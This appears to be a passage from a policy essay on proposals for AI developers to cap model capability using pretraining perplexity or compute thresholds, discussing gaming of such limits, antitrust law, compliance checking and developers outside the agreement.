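Companies that agree to limit their models' capability need a way to measure it, and on 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026). A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model that gives it one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Pretraining loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity. Under the proposal, each developer would promise not to go below a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

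Pachocki published OpenAI's figures and admitted that they showed competitors more clearly where the company stood. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanks the company for accepting that disadvantage and quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's remark that this was more than Anthropic had done. Anthropic followed twelve days later with its own figures, making this a small race to the top.

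Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit. Loss describes a model after pretraining, so it misses much of what the model later learns through reinforcement learning, such as how to write code or solve scientific problems. Developers could also easily game it, and if a rule capped pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning.

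The last of these drawbacks is the most serious, because the limit would change what companies build without necessarily slowing them down. It would also restrict developers that rely heavily on reinforcement learning less than those whose strength is pretraining. A developer could game the limit by leaving text similar to the test text out of its training data, so that its model predicts the test text less well and appears to comply. Developers would also all have to use the same test text, whereas OpenAI's figures come from its own code.

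Most existing laws use computing power to decide which models they cover, but this measure may miss capable ones. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December that most Claude models released in 2026 had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The FRONTIER Act, the leading bill in Congress, covers only models above 10²⁶, so it might miss some of the most capable models in the world, depending on how officials count. Anthropic's own draft has a lower threshold and would cover more of them. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz prefers perplexity to computing power because much of the recent progress comes from using computers more efficiently.

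A law could set thresholds for several measures, such as loss, computing power and scores on outside tests, and apply to any model that crossed at least one. That would be harder to game, but it would give the companies more to argue about.

### Competition law and outsiders

Competition law exists to prevent rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. If three carmakers agreed to delay their new models by a year, customers would have fewer cars to choose from and would probably pay more for them. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination on the pace of AI development are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

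American law leaves some room for competitors to agree to slow down. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that applies a "rule of reason" to joint research and standard-setting, which means weighing an arrangement's benefits against its harm to competition instead of treating it as illegal from the start. Gan would separate standards for safety and pace from agreements on prices or output. But the law firm Crowell & Moring has warned that even the Accord's regular meetings on standards, which don't deal with the pace of development, may raise antitrust concerns.

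Pachocki's plan may partly avoid the problem, because each developer would adopt the limits individually. A court might still find an agreement if the companies had worked out the limits together. A law would avoid the problem altogether, since companies that obey the same statute haven't conspired. It would also answer part of Karpf's objection, because elected officials, rather than the companies, would set the pace.

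Compliance would also be difficult to check. If every developer slows down equally, a company that secretly speeds up gains as much as it would in an open race. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. The comparison is encouraging about evaluators' access but less so about their power, because bank supervisors work for a public authority that can punish the bank. Evaluators who depend on the company's goodwill could lose their access for reporting something awkward.

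Developers outside an agreement are another obstacle. Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms, but the risk in it depends on the most capable AI system in the world, whoever owns it. If a third firm kept racing and took the lead, the first two would face the same risk however slowly they moved. All the Accord's signatories are American, so Chinese developers remain free to keep racing, and the size of the American lead limits how long the signatories can wait.

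The White House has made a small start on that problem by setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei welcomed in his second essay. The two governments can use it to tell each other about accidents, but not to verify the speed of a training run.
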